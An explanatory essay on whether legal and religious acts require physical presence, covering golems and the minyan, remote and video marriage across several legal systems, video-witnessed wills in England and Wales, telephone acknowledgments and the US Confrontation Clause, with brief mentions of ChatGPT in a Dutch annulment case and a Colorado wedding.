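Most of these jurists accept a transmitted voice but not a reproduced one. Auerbach rejects any voice that has passed through a wire, so for him a live reader on a loudspeaker counts no more than a computer. An echo is an exception to the majority's distinction because it carries a live sound but does not count. A parrot is hard to classify because it repeats words it once heard but makes the sound live. A person talking in his sleep may even produce new words, but without intending them.

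A synthetic voice reading the Megillah would be another awkward case, because the words are ancient but no person performed the reading. Feinstein could trace the sound back through the equipment without reaching a reader. Al-Kasani would find no competent reciter behind a synthetic recitation of the Qur'an. Al-Zawawi might still allow the listener a reward, since he tied it to the quality of the listening. For the reading itself to count under Feinstein's or al-Kasani's stricter test, someone would have to argue that the machine is the reader and has a mind and, in Jewish law, a duty of its own.

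### The man who did not answer

In the Talmud, a sage called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Ze'era. Ze'era speaks to the man and gets no reply. He concludes that the man was made by his colleagues, or by magicians (the Aramaic is ambiguous), and tells him to return to dust. Later Jewish writers called such a creature a golem.

Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, asked whether a golem could be the tenth member of a minyan. People said that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made one. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) translates his answer, which includes an argument for counting the golem. The Talmud regards someone who raises an orphan as that child's parent, and the works of the righteous as their offspring, so a golem made by a righteous Jew might belong to the people of Israel.

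Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not count toward a minyan because Ze'era had destroyed one. Ashkenazi did not consider this murder, since he read Genesis as forbidding only the killing of a person formed inside another person. But he reasoned that Ze'era would not have destroyed something useful, and a golem that could complete a minyan would have been useful.

This inference is weak, because people sometimes destroy useful things that are dangerous. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, recorded such a case. According to the family story, Elijah feared that his golem would destroy the world, so he tore God's name from its forehead, and it scratched his face as he did so. Nevins later lists the golem's lack of a human birth among the reasons for keeping it out of the minyan, but Ashkenazi uses that point only to explain why Ze'era was not a murderer.

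Emden could not see why his father had been in doubt. Children and people whom the law considers mentally incompetent do not count toward the ten, he wrote, even though they are Jews and have some understanding, which a golem lacks. He acknowledged that Rava's man might have been able to hear, since he had gone where he was sent, and that Jewish law treats a person who hears but cannot speak as fully competent. But he argued that a creature able to hear would also have been able to speak, so the man must have followed gestures, like a dog trained to run errands, and was only an animal in human form.

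Emden's reason is more relevant to a talking machine than his father's because it concerns the mind. But his evidence was the golem's silence when Ze'era spoke to it, and that evidence would be missing for a machine that answered. A quorum also doesn't require every member to be thinking about the prayers. Heller cites an authority who discusses counting a man who is asleep. A sleeping man still has the standing of a competent adult Jew, even though he is not using his mind.

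### Nevins on robots

Nevins wrote his responsum for the Conservative movement's law committee, which approved it 18–0 in June 2019. He concluded that a robot may help with a religious duty but cannot perform it. A robot may bring a prayer book or prayer shawl to someone who cannot move, but a person who has the duty must carry out the ritual. He cited as precedent a Talmudic ruling on food that Jews set out to extend how far they may walk on the Sabbath. An elephant or a monkey may carry the food, but a person must receive it at the other end for the act to be valid.

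His main reason is that machines lack what a commandment requires. He wrote that they may calculate and even generate speech, but they "cannot feel responsible, fear failure, or love". He recognized that defining a person by such abilities is dangerous, since some human beings lack them. He answered that those people, unlike machines, still belong to a class whose members generally have them.

That protects people with disabilities, but it makes membership of the class decisive. A machine that developed a sense of guilt would meet Nevins's objection about abilities but might still be outside the class. He wrote that machines "currently" have no sense of self or obligation, which seems to leave the matter open. His formal ruling is firmer, holding that machines that follow commands "do not become humans", much less members of the Jewish covenant.

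In *Thinking about AI* (New Jersey Jewish News, 2023), he admitted that language models able to write coherent original texts had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years. He did not have to change his conclusion, because it had never relied on machines being unable to speak. In a later lecture, reported by The Jewish Chronicle, he said the difference between humans and machines lies in embodied experience, such as shame over mistakes, joy and pain.

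The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025) complains that Jewish discussion of AI often begins and ends with the golem. It also concedes that the analogy can seem strained, since a golem has a body and AI is code. This difference matters for a minyan because Reisner's rule requires the ten to be in one place. Rava's man could stand in the synagogue with the other nine, so the rabbis had to ask what he was. A program running on a distant server would fail Reisner's rule even if it had a mind.

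## Can a couple marry at a distance?

A wedding usually needs more people than a shofar blast, which needs one performer and one listener. The couple agree to marry, an officiant leads the ceremony or receives their consent, and witnesses can later confirm that it happened. An Islamic marriage normally also involves the bride's guardian, as Ismail, Azahari and Daud note in *Mutaqaddimīn and Muta’akhkhirīn’s Views on the Issue of Online Marriage Contract*.

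Legal systems differ on which of these people must be present. The requirements below come from the Vatican's code, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 1990 resolution, the *Dutch Civil Code*, and guidance from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) and Douglas County, Colorado.

| System | The couple | Officiant | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic canon law (Latin Church) | In person or by proxy | A priest, deacon or authorised lay person, unless none is available | Two |
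| Islamic law, according to the Academy | No condition stated | None mentioned | Two |
| Dutch civil law | In person, or by proxy with the justice minister's permission | A registrar | Two to four |
| Colorado civil law | May conduct the ceremony themselves | Optional | None need sign |

### Why a groom may be absent and a penitent may not

Canon 1057 provides that the couple's consent "makes marriage" and that no human power can supply it for them. Canon 1104 requires the two to be present together, but it lets either of them attend by proxy. The absent person must choose the proxy, name the intended spouse and sign a mandate, which a priest or two witnesses normally sign as well. The proxy must act personally. If the absent person withdraws the mandate or loses their sanity before the proxy speaks, the marriage is invalid, even if nobody at the ceremony knows, because the proxy only conveys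 consent that the absent person must still hold.

The two parties do not have to consent at the same moment. According to Adoremus' *What Makes a Marriage?* (2025), one party's consent only has to last until the other consents, and with a proxy the two decisions may be far apart in time.

An absent penitent cannot use a similar arrangement, partly because the priest acts as judge in confession. His role in marriage is different. In Latin Catholic teaching the couple give the sacrament to each other, and the Catholic Treasury Network describes the priest as the Church's "chief official witness".

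That difference only partly explains the rules, since a messenger could carry a priest's decision as easily as a groom's. The history of marriage explains more. People married by many different customs long before there was a Church, and Adoremus holds that Christ added grace to the existing contract without prescribing a ceremony. In principle, then, whatever is enough to make the contract is also enough to make the sacrament. Adoremus concludes that a couple could in theory marry by telephone, radio or letter if the law that binds them allowed it.

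Church law does not currently allow a couple to marry at a distance. Dzierżon (2017), in *The Form of Expressing Matrimonial Consent Specified in can. 1104 § 1-2*, reports that Catholics could once marry by letter but now cannot marry by letter, telephone or social media. Several canon lawyers he cites defend the rule, arguing that a marriage is one agreement and not two separate consents. They considered a Second World War practice in which a soldier gave his consent before a military representative, who sent the papers to his fiancée's home town, where she gave hers before an official and two witnesses. In 1949 the Holy Office ruled that the requirement of presence also applied to baptised non-Catholics. Adoremus thinks the requirement no longer applies to them, though some authorities Dzierżon cites disagree.

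The argument about a single agreement is a weak objection to video. On a video call both people can consent within seconds of each other, whereas a groom with a proxy may have made up his mind weeks earlier. Canon 1108 offers a better objection. It requires the officiant to be present, ask for the couple's consent and receive it in front of two witnesses, and a proxy can at least be asked in person. But the Church made this rule and could change it. When experts revising the previous code proposed abolishing proxy marriage, the Church kept it because so many people were migrating, which would also be a reason to allow video.

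Eastern Catholic churches are stricter. Canon 837 of their code, reproduced in IntraText's *CCEO*, bars marriage by proxy unless a particular church's own law permits it. Eastern Catholics also need a priest's blessing for a valid marriage, so the priest does more than witness the marriage, and the couple's position is closer to that of a penitent in confession.

### Witnesses who listen to a call

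In resolution 52, the Fiqh Academy accepted contracts made by telephone and telex, but it excluded marriage. It also excluded currency exchange, in which both sides must take possession in each other's presence, and a type of advance sale in which the buyer must pay the full price immediately. All three require something beyond agreement, which for marriage is the presence of two witnesses. The Academy did not explain why the witnesses could not listen to the call.

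The Saudi mufti Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz thought a couple could marry at a distance. A man living abroad asked IslamQA whether he could marry a woman by telephoning her father. The father would say "I marry my daughter" to him, and he would reply "I accept" while two Muslim witnesses listened over loudspeakers. The woman had agreed but would not have to speak. Ibn Baz replied that the marriage would be valid if the arrangement was genuine and not a way of cheating someone.

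The Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America tried to address the risk of cheating in an answer reproduced by About Islam (2024). It accepts marriage over a link with sound and video. It also accepts marriage by telephone if the couple already know each other and the witnesses can hear them. Those conditions make sense if the worry is impersonation, since a witness who hears a stranger accept a proposal cannot tell who accepted it. The Assembly rejected Friday prayer by live stream, which is compatible with its position on marriage because a congregation has to gather, while a witness only has to perceive what happened and know who did it.

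Kuwait's Fatwa Authority has also approved marriage contracts over the internet, in reply to a question from the Ministry of Justice, according to The Times Kuwait's *Marriage via the internet and means of communication*. It is hard to tell which view now prevails. The English summary of Khalid al-Hajiri's *إجراء عقد الزواج بوسائل الاتصال الحديثة* attributes both positions to "most contemporary jurists". Al-Hajiri favours allowing such marriages with safeguards.

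### Weddings by telegraph and telephone

In 1876 W. H. Storey, an army signal operator at Camp Grant, Arizona, could not get leave to marry Clara Choate in San Diego, and no minister lived within hundreds of miles of the camp. Futility Closet's *Wire Bonds* (2016) reprints a newspaper's account of their wedding by telegraph. Storey reasoned that if a contract by telegraph was binding, a marriage should be too. Choate travelled to the camp, and a Methodist pastor 650 miles away read the service while an operator transmitted it word for word. The couple sent back "I do", signed with their own names, and replied "It is done" when the pastor told them to join hands.

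Only the officiant was absent from that wedding, so the bride and groom could see each other and join hands. At a telephone wedding in Iowa in 1911, the minister, bride and groom were in three different places. The minister told the couple to "join hands over the wire", and they answered that they had, according to a report in Papers Past. Newspapers covering an early telephone wedding in Pennsylvania pointed out that the operators on the line were not witnesses, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *During WWII, Williamsport teen married beau by telephone call* (2023).

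American law gave Storey's reasoning some support. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Marriage Laws and Decisions*, a manual from the first half of the twentieth century, explained that the law treats marriage "as it considers all other civil contracts", and that the test is whether the parties are willing and able to contract. But more depends on a marriage than on most contracts. In 1881 *Another Wedding by Telegraph*, an article in New Zealand's *Wairarapa Daily Times*, expressed surprise that couples would expose themselves and their children to lawsuits without a very strong reason. It seemed to make an exception for couples when one of them might die before they could meet.

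### Where does a video wedding take place?

In May 2020 the county clerk in Provo, Utah, began marrying couples online, because some residents could not safely collect a marriage licence in person during the pandemic. According to The Forward's *In a blow to Israel’s religious establishment*, officials did not expect how useful this would be to couples in countries with restrictive marriage laws.

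Israel, one of those countries, has no civil marriage of its own but recognises civil unions formed abroad. The Media Line's *Israeli Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Online Civil Marriages* reports that the authorities registered three Utah marriages in December 2020 before the interior minister, Aryeh Deri, stopped the registrations. His ministry later argued that Israeli law applied because the couples had been in Israel during the ceremony. On 7 March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the ministry to register such marriages. But Religion Clause (2023) notes that the judges decided only what a registry clerk must do with the couple's documents and left open whether the marriages were valid.

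Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled in *Beschluss XII ZB 244/22* (2024) that a couple who wed by video had never married. The two Nigerians were living in Germany when they held the wedding before an official in Utah in May 2021. The German authorities doubted the marriage, so the couple applied to marry again, and the registry office asked the courts whether the first wedding prevented this. The court ruled that it did not, because German law requires anyone who marries in Germany to do so before a registrar, with both partners there in person at the same time. It held that the wedding took place where the couple declared their consent, and that a declaration by one of them in Germany would have been enough to place it in Germany.

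Some German scholars had argued that the marriage happened in Utah, since under Utah's law it took effect only when the authority there registered it. The court called this circular, because one must decide that Utah's law applies before consulting it. Conflict of Laws' *Trending Topics in German PIL 2024* defends the older approach on the grounds that in German law an authority's involvement is what turns a contract into a marriage. The disagreement is about whether the couple's location or the officiant's matters most.

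The court's treatment of proxies is harder to defend. Germany can recognise a foreign wedding by proxy because the proxies declare the couple's consent abroad. Two people who stay in Germany can therefore be validly married by substitutes in another country, but not by speaking for themselves over a video link to it. The judges conceded that the two procedures might achieve essentially the same result, but said that only the legislature could change the rule. They added that a foreign official would usually have no reason to check for obstacles under German law, such as a sham marriage. That concern is sensible, but it also applies to proxy weddings.

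EAPIL's *Match in Virtual Heaven?* (2024) criticised the judgment for restricting people who cannot travel, and mentioned that a court in Lebanon had accepted a Utah wedding between two Lebanese residents. One reader, Gilles Cuniberti, replied that Germany presumably wants its registrar to check that the couple consent and understand the commitment, which would explain why the place of consent matters. A video call might serve both purposes, but only if a German registrar took part.

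In another German case, a Turkish man in Berlin had married a Bulgarian woman over a video link to a minister in Utah. According to IPRspr, a collection of German decisions, German authorities must accept such a marriage if another European Union country has registered it and issued a marriage certificate.

### The missing declaration in Zwolle

On 19 April 2025 a Dutch couple held their wedding in Zwolle with everyone in the same room. They wanted a relaxed ceremony, so they asked a friend to serve as registrar for the day, with a municipal registrar supervising. On 5 January 2026 the District Court of Overijssel ruled that the couple had not legally married and ordered the city to remove the marriage certificate from its register.

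Article 1:67 of the Dutch code requires the couple to state that they accept each other as spouses and will faithfully fulfil the duties that the law attaches to marriage. The friend read a different text, which the judgment quotes and the law firm BUREN's bulletin *オランダ判例速報* (2026) translates into Japanese. He asked the groom whether he promised to stand by the bride every day, and the bride whether she chose the groom again. The promises were about laughing together, and about teasing and supporting each other in hard times. He then pronounced them a team and "a crazy couple", as Dawn's *‘I don’t’: AI wedding vows fall foul of Dutch law* (2026) translates it, and congratulated them on being officially married.

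The couple had not made their declaration, although the registrar had made his. The judges considered whether the vows expressed the same declaration in other words, but found too little basis for that. The couple argued that they had meant to marry and that the officials should have corrected the mistake on the spot. They asked to at least keep their wedding date. The court was sympathetic but said it could not ignore the law.

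According to the judgment, the friend had used ChatGPT to write the text, and the case became known as a story about AI. The couple deny that he did, and say in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026) that he wrote the speech himself and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. They also recall that a guest asked the supervising registrar whether the couple should repeat their "I do" when they cut the cake, and that the registrar thought it unnecessary. Another official noticed the omission later, while listening to a recording of the ceremony. The couple have since married again.

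The outcome would be the same on either account, and also if the friend had written the same words without a computer, because the declaration would still have been missing. If ChatGPT had written a speech that included the declaration, the couple would have met the article's requirement by agreeing to it before the registrar and witnesses. A chatbot may have caused the error or failed to catch it, but the court did not hold that using a machine to draft a wedding speech is forbidden.

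Canon law is less strict about wording. In Adoremus's view, "I take you to be my wife" would be enough, and departing from the official text makes a wedding irregular but not invalid. Dzierżon adds that even a nod can express valid consent if it clearly means marriage, though silence cannot. The Zwolle vows might have met that standard, since everyone present understood that the couple were there to marry.

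### A recording and a chatbot as officiant

By 1900, a phonograph recording had reportedly replaced a live officiant at a wedding. *Married by Phonograph* (1900), a story in the trade magazine The Phonogram, describes a settlement in northern Manitoba that a clergyman visited once every four years. A groom who did not want to wait rode to Winnipeg, had a justice of the peace speak the marriage service into a phonograph, and took the recording home. Two couples stood before the machine and answered the recorded questions.

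The story may be invented, since the magazine had phonographs to promote. If it is true, the couples gave their consent live to a recording of the officiant. He could not have heard their answers, so the weddings would not meet canon 1108, which requires the officiant to receive the couple's consent. But canon 1116 lets a couple marry before two witnesses alone if they cannot reach an authorised officiant without great difficulty and expect this to last for a month. A Catholic couple in such a place today could therefore marry validly with a phonograph playing the officiant's words, because they would not need an officiant.

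ChatGPT led a wedding in Morrison, Colorado, in June 2023 on a similar basis. Reece Wiench and Deyton Truitt had five days to plan it before Truitt deployed with the Army, according to FOX 13's *ChatGPT officiates Colorado wedding for Army soldier and bride before deployment*. The bride's father suggested the chatbot. By his account in Government Technology's *Where did ChatGPT recently officiate a wedding?*, it first refused on the grounds that it had no eyes and no body. It then produced a ceremony, which guests heard through speakers covered with robot masks. Longmont Leader's *AI creates Colorado matrimony ceremony* reports that ChatGPT supplied the welcome, the speech and the closing remarks, but not the vows.

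Colorado does not recognise AI as an officiant, but it lets couples marry themselves, so the marriage's validity did not depend on the chatbot. The same ceremony would not have been valid in Zwolle, even with a legally correct declaration, because Dutch couples must make the declaration before a registrar.

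## Must the witness to a signature be in the room?

Wedding witnesses watch an event so that they can vouch for it later. The Talmud limits what counts as watching for witnesses to the new moon, whose testimony set the start of each month. According to Sefaria's *Rosh Hashanah 24a*, people who saw the moon only as a reflection in water or a glass lantern, or through thin clouds, may not testify about it.

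The medieval commentator Rabbeinu Hananel described a man who sees the shape of the moon in water, then looks up and finds nothing in the sky. Heller takes his point to be that a distorting medium leaves doubt about whether the witness saw the moon at all. The rabbis could accept little doubt because the first sliver of a new moon is easy to mistake and rival sects wanted to disrupt the calendar. The same page of Talmud voids the testimony of two witnesses if one puts the moon three plough handles above the horizon and the other puts it at five.

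Rabbis were more lenient when precision mattered less. Many let people say the monthly blessing over a fuller moon seen through glass. Samuel Aboab, a rabbi in Venice and a contemporary of Galileo, wanted a person who had seen the moon only through a glass to say the blessing if someone nearby could see it with the naked eye.

In 1967 Betzalel Stern seemed to reverse this order. He thought television was good enough for testimony, where a witness only has to know what happened, but not for a blessing, which requires seeing the thing itself. His view fits the lantern rule if the rabbis objected to lanterns for misleading people, but not if they objected to any indirect view, however clear.

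Heller suggests that the modern equivalent of the moon in the water would be not knowing whether one is watching a live person, a recording or a simulation. In 2021 he thought it was still fairly easy to tell. That is less certain now that software can imitate a face and voice during a live call.

### In sight or within earshot

A witness to the moon only has to see it, but the witnesses to a will and the person making it (the testator) have to perceive each other. Under the Wills Act 1837, which still governs wills in England and Wales, the testator must sign, or acknowledge the signature, in the presence of two witnesses. Each witness must then sign, or acknowledge their own signature, in the testator's presence. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform there, gives two reasons for such care. Nobody can prove a will until the testator has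 died, perhaps decades after signing it, and forgers are usually the testator's relatives, friends or carers.

English courts decide whether a witness was present by asking whether there was a line of sight. Brook (2021), in *Why video witnessing of wills could sound the death-knell for formalities*, traces the rule to *Casson v Dade*, which confirmed in 1781 that a person on the other side of a window counts as present. The government's *Guidance on making wills using video-conferencing* applies the rule to witnesses watching through the open door of a house or vehicle, from a corridor, or across a garden.

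Many American courts have asked instead whether the witnesses were in the testator's "conscious presence". Under this test, the testator must know, through any of the senses, where the witnesses are and what they are doing, and must be able to see them easily by looking. Some courts accept hearing alone. Carr's opinion for the Ohio Court of Appeals in *Whitacre v. Crowe* (2012) surveys how courts elsewhere applied the test.

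| Where the witnesses signed | Case | In the testator's presence? |
|---|---|---|
| In the doorway of the testator's room, eight feet away | Minnesota, 1962 | Yes |
| In another room, where the testator could see their hands only by moving | Virginia, 1853 | Yes |
| In another room 25 feet away, out of sight but talking audibly about the signing | California, 1947 | Yes |
| On a porch, with no evidence that the bedridden testator could have followed what they were doing | New Hampshire, 2005 | No |
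| Elsewhere, while one of them told the testator about it by telephone | Mississippi, 1977 | No |

The Mississippi witness told the testator by phone as he signed, so the testator knew about as much as the woman in California, who heard her witnesses from another room. The Mississippi court said that presence lets everyone know that the paper is the will and not a substitute, and lets the witnesses check that the testator is of sound mind. A caller can say which paper he is signing but can't show it, though the California witnesses didn't show theirs either. The cases probably differ because the California witnesses signed immediately after the woman did, as part of one continuous event, which left little time for anyone to switch the document.

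### A monitor that worked one way

Kay Whitacre signed her will in Ohio in May 2010. She was ill and, as one of the witnesses understood it, did not want strangers to see her, so the two witnesses stayed on the floor below and watched her on a monitor. According to her daughter Victoria, a brother then took the will downstairs for them to sign. The will left everything to Victoria and did not mention three of Kay's five children, who challenged it.

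Ohio's statute required the witnesses to sign within range of the testator's senses, and it excluded anything seen or heard through a telephone or electronic link. The trial court rejected the will partly because the witnesses had "technically" never seen Whitacre sign. The appeal court upheld that result for a different reason. Carr called the argument about the monitor a "red herring" because the equipment carried sound and pictures only from Whitacre to the witnesses. The court therefore had to decide whether she could tell, without the equipment, that they were signing.

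Victoria swore that the doors were open, that someone had turned off a fan, and that the witnesses' voices carried to her mother's room, 12 to 15 feet away. Two of the three judges thought this was not enough, because nothing showed what the witnesses had said or that Whitacre knew at the time that they were signing her will. Judge Belfance dissented because the statute requires only that the witnesses be within range of the testator's hearing and does not mention understanding.

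Under the majority's test, the will might have been valid if a witness had shouted up the stairs that they were signing it, but the same words over a two-way video link would not have helped, because the statute excludes such links. The court never decided whether someone who watches a signing on a monitor has seen it.

### A deed acknowledged by telephone

Notaries faced the same problem much earlier, with the telephone. Someone who acknowledges a deed confirms to an officer that they signed it, and the officer certifies this for anyone who later relies on the document. Some American states had special rules for married women, presumably to protect a wife from being pressured by her husband into signing away property.

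In *Banning v. Banning* (1889), a wife had acknowledged a deed to a notary by telephone. The Supreme Court of California held that the notary's certificate was conclusive, since it was in due form and nobody had challenged it for fraud, duress or mistake. In a later opinion, Justice De Haven explained the decision on narrower grounds than approval of remote notarisation. He said the wife could not escape the deed because the people who received it had relied on a certificate that looked regular, and nobody had shown that they knew about the telephone call.

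An Idaho court took the opposite view in 1920 when it considered a mortgage that a Mrs Bertholf had acknowledged by telephone. It held that state law required her to appear before the officer in person, so the officer had no power to take her acknowledgment by telephone. The acknowledgment was therefore void, even though the certificate was correct in form and nobody suspected fraud.

When a notary did not meet the signer in person, the California court protected the people who had trusted the certificate, while the Idaho court protected the signer. If the purpose of the meeting was to shield wives from pressure, Idaho had the better argument, because a notary on the telephone cannot know who is standing beside the speaker.

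### Video wills in England and Wales

In spring 2020, hospitals and care homes in England and Wales restricted visits just as more people wanted to make wills. Most relatives at home were unsuitable witnesses, because a gift in a will to a witness or a witness's spouse is void. It was unclear whether a witness could legally watch the signing by video call instead.

In 2017 the Law Commission suggested that witnessing a will by video probably would not count as being present, and cited a 1948 case, *In the Goods of Chalcraft*. Brook argues that the case does not support this. The testator had taken morphine and was losing her faculties, and the judge was asking whether she was mentally as well as physically present. The judge also favoured "a certain degree of latitude" about witnessing when a document was clearly meant as a will.

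A government order that took effect on 28 September 2020 extended "presence" to include presence by "videoconference or other visual transmission". It covered wills made since 31 January, including those already made by video when people did not know whether they were valid. The Ministry of Justice denied that this was retrospective, arguing that nobody considers a will's validity until the person who made it has died.

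The order applied only to witnesses. If a testator was too weak to write, the person signing for them still had to be physically present. Brook mentions a reported case in which a testator instructed someone over a video link to sign for them. The will would probably be invalid, even though solicitors were involved.

Under *Guidance on making wills using video-conferencing*, making a will by video took at least two calls. On the first, the testator showed the document to the camera and signed it, and the witnesses had to see the signature being written, not just the testator's head and shoulders. Someone then took or posted the same document to the witnesses, ideally within 24 hours. On the second call, the witnesses normally signed while the testator watched. If the witnesses were in different places, each signed on a separate call. If the testator died while the document was in the post,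 the new will was not valid.

Few people seem to have used the procedure. The law firm Burges Salmon (2023) cites a 2021 study in which only 14% of private client lawyers had used electronic witnessing. The firm's own clients mostly signed on garden tables, through windows or on car bonnets, stepping up to the document in turn.

The government extended the emergency permission once, then let it lapse at the end of January 2024, whereas the Methodist trial of online communion did not end. DMA Law's *Video Witnessing of Wills No Longer Legal* quotes a government statement that called video witnessing "a last resort" because of the risks of undue influence and of mistakes in the formalities. Abbott notes in *Is witnessing wills via video legal in England and Wales?* (2024) that witnesses may still watch through a window or across a large open space.

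### What the camera can and cannot show

The English rules replaced the shared room with four safeguards:

- a live link on which the testator and witnesses could see one another sign, since watching a recording did not count
- an identity check, such as a passport or driving licence, if the witnesses did not know the testator
- a recording of the calls, kept in case of a later challenge
- a single document that everyone signed, with no second copy for the witnesses

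The first and last were legal requirements. The guidance recommended the other two.

These safeguards are most effective for proving identity. A recording that shows a passport may be better evidence than the memory of a neighbour who watched the signing ten years earlier. Video is also reasonably good for judging mental capacity, because the witnesses can talk to the testator and a court can later watch the conversation. A short call in which the testator reads out a standard declaration is much weaker evidence of capacity.

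A recording meant to protect a will can also invalidate it. English courts presume that a will is valid if it looks properly signed, unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, which Brook warns a recording could supply. She cites a 1969 case, *Re Groffman*, in which the judge was sure that the document stated what the dead man wanted, but had to reject it because the two witnesses had not been together when he signed or acknowledged his signature. If a video call drops out during the signing, a recording of the lapse could lead a court to reject the will in the same way.

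The hardest thing for a witness to judge by video is whether the testator is free from pressure. In the study that Burges Salmon quotes, 44% of the lawyers raised the risk of undue influence. Elderly testators may need relatives to set up the call, and a relative who stays in the room can influence the testator off camera.

Witnesses in the room don't protect a testator much from coercion either, because they usually see only the signing, and the pressure may have come weeks before. The Law Commission thinks undue influence is too hard to prove under existing law, and wants judges to be able to infer it from reasonable grounds for suspicion. The person defending the will would then have to show that the testator had decided freely. This reform would help whether the witnesses were in the room or on a screen, and would probably do more against coercion than a rule about where witnesses must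 be.

Signing a will over video probably remains a solemn act. Signing before witnesses encourages people to think about what they are doing, and holding each page to a camera, declaring their intention aloud and returning for a second call might encourage this more than signing on a car bonnet. But the extra steps also give people more chances to make a mistake that invalidates the will.

### When someone else makes the signature

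The 1837 Act allows another person to sign a will for the testator "in his presence and by his direction". The decision must still be the testator's, but a signature written by someone else is little evidence of that, so the testator's presence has to make up for it. Brook therefore thinks the government was sensible to keep this part of the rule unchanged in 2020. The Law Commission would add a protection by cancelling any gift to the person who signs, as the law already does for witnesses.

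The telegraph had separated messages from handwriting long before. The sender of a telegram never touched the paper the recipient read, so a court could not identify the sender by comparing handwriting. Sargent's opinion for the Supreme Court of New Hampshire in *Howley v. Whipple* (1869) sets out one party's answer. Courts had accepted a letter without proof of the handwriting when it answered a letter addressed to its supposed writer. The party argued that a reply by telegram deserved the same treatment. The person who answers is nearly always the person addressed, the party reasoned, so the exchange could identify the sender without handwriting.

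Electronic signatures raise the same difficulty for wills, since anyone with access to a device might be able to add one. The government refused to allow them in 2020 because of the risks of fraud and undue influence. In 2025 the Law Commission recommended accepting electronic wills if people make them on a "reliable system". The system would have to link each signature to the person who made it at the time of signing, distinguish the will from copies, and prevent anyone from altering or destroying it without the testator's authority.

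For electronic wills, the Commission would let witnesses attend by video. It would also let someone sign for the testator over a video link, which the 2020 order did not allow. A reliable system could show who made that signature, but not whether someone off camera had told the testator what to say.

Another of the Commission's recommendations would make presence less important for every kind of will. Courts could give effect to a document or recording that fails the formal requirements if it clearly shows what the person wanted and they still wanted it when they died. Witnesses would provide good evidence of a will, but their absence would no longer always invalidate it. Brook predicted in 2021 that failed video wills would increase demand for a power like this. She notes that Australian courts, which already have one, have accepted a DVD and an unsent text message as wills. In one case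 the judge refused a computer file because the woman who wrote it knew she still had to print and sign it.

Brook worries mainly about people who know that a draft has no legal force. If they change their minds, they have no reason to destroy it, and a court might later enforce wishes they had given up. The Commission's condition that the wishes must have lasted until death addresses this, though a court may have little evidence that someone had changed their mind.

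None of these proposals is law yet. *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law* (Patterson, 2026) notes that an ordinary home computer or cloud account would not meet the Commission's standard, and that a system that would "does not yet exist". The government was due to respond in full within a year of the report's publication in May 2025, but had not done so by 25 November 2026. On that date, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reported that the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, had told a House of Lords committee that work was "actively progressing".

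## Must accuser, accused and judge share a courtroom?

Unlike a witness to a will, who usually helps the person signing it, a prosecution witness may help to imprison someone. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused in a criminal prosecution the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". The Supreme Court has found four elements in this right: the witness must be physically present, take an oath, submit to cross-examination (questioning by the other side), and testify where the jury can observe his or her manner.

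The oath reminds witnesses that lying is a crime, cross-examination tests their memory and honesty, and jurors watch their manner to judge whether to believe them. A video link can preserve all three, at least roughly. Physical presence adds pressure on witnesses, who may hesitate to accuse someone falsely when that person is in front of them. For nearly forty years American courts have disagreed about whether a screen or a camera removes that pressure, and when a judge may allow one even if it does.

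### A screen in an Iowa courtroom

In August 1985 two 13-year-old girls were camping in an Iowa backyard. They said a man with a stocking over his head came into their tent, shone a flashlight in their eyes and warned them not to look at him. The state charged a neighbour with sexually assaulting them. At his trial, the judge used a new state law to put a large screen between the defendant and the witness stand. With the lights adjusted, he could see the girls dimly, but they could not see him. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the screen had not hampered cross-examination.

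The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two in *Coy v. Iowa* (1988). Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion held that the accused is entitled to meet trial witnesses face to face. He relied partly on the Latin roots of "confront", which mean "against" and "forehead". He also argued that it is harder to lie about someone "to his face", and that those who do so will often be less convincing. Witnesses need not look at the accused, but jurors may draw their own conclusions if a witness keeps looking away.

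Scalia also used Iowa's argument against the state. Iowa wanted the screen because facing the accused can traumatise a witness, so it could hardly deny that his presence has a strong effect. But that effect may not separate liars from honest witnesses, since both may falter. Scalia admitted that confrontation might upset a truthful victim, and accepted this as a consequence of the right. Mayers (1989) criticised the decision as badly reasoned in "Coy v. Iowa: A Constitutional Right of Intimidation".

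The dissent cited John Henry Wigmore, a leading scholar of evidence law, who thought that confrontation existed only to make cross-examination possible. He attributed any unsettling effect on a false witness to the presence of the court rather than the accused. Scalia doubted this and complained that Wigmore had offered no support for it. If Wigmore was right, the Iowa screen did the accused very little harm, because the girls still testified before a judge and jury. Testimony from home, even over a perfect video link, would harm the accused more, because the witness would not be in the courtroom.

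### A finding about the particular child

*Coy* left open whether the right had any exceptions. Two years later, in *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed one by five votes to four. Maryland had charged Sandra Craig, who ran a kindergarten, with sexually abusing a six-year-old girl who went there. The girl and three other children testified in a separate room with the prosecutor and defence lawyer, while the judge, jury and Craig watched on a monitor in the courtroom. Craig could speak to her lawyer over an electronic link, but the children could not see her. An expert had predicted that one child would probably stop talking and "curl up" if made to testify in the courtroom.

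Under *Craig*, a witness may testify without facing the accused only if this is necessary to further an important public policy and something else assures that the testimony is reliable. When the witness is a child, the judge must hear evidence about that particular child and find that the accused's presence would cause trauma beyond ordinary nervousness. If the courtroom is what frightens the child, the child should testify somewhere less intimidating, with the accused present.

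Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that the clause could not require a face-to-face meeting in every case, because courts had long admitted some statements by people who never testify, such as the last words of a murder victim. She thought the oath, cross-examination and the jury's view of the children made their testimony reliable enough. She also cited evidence that a child may be too frightened to testify effectively, in which case confrontation makes the truth harder to find.

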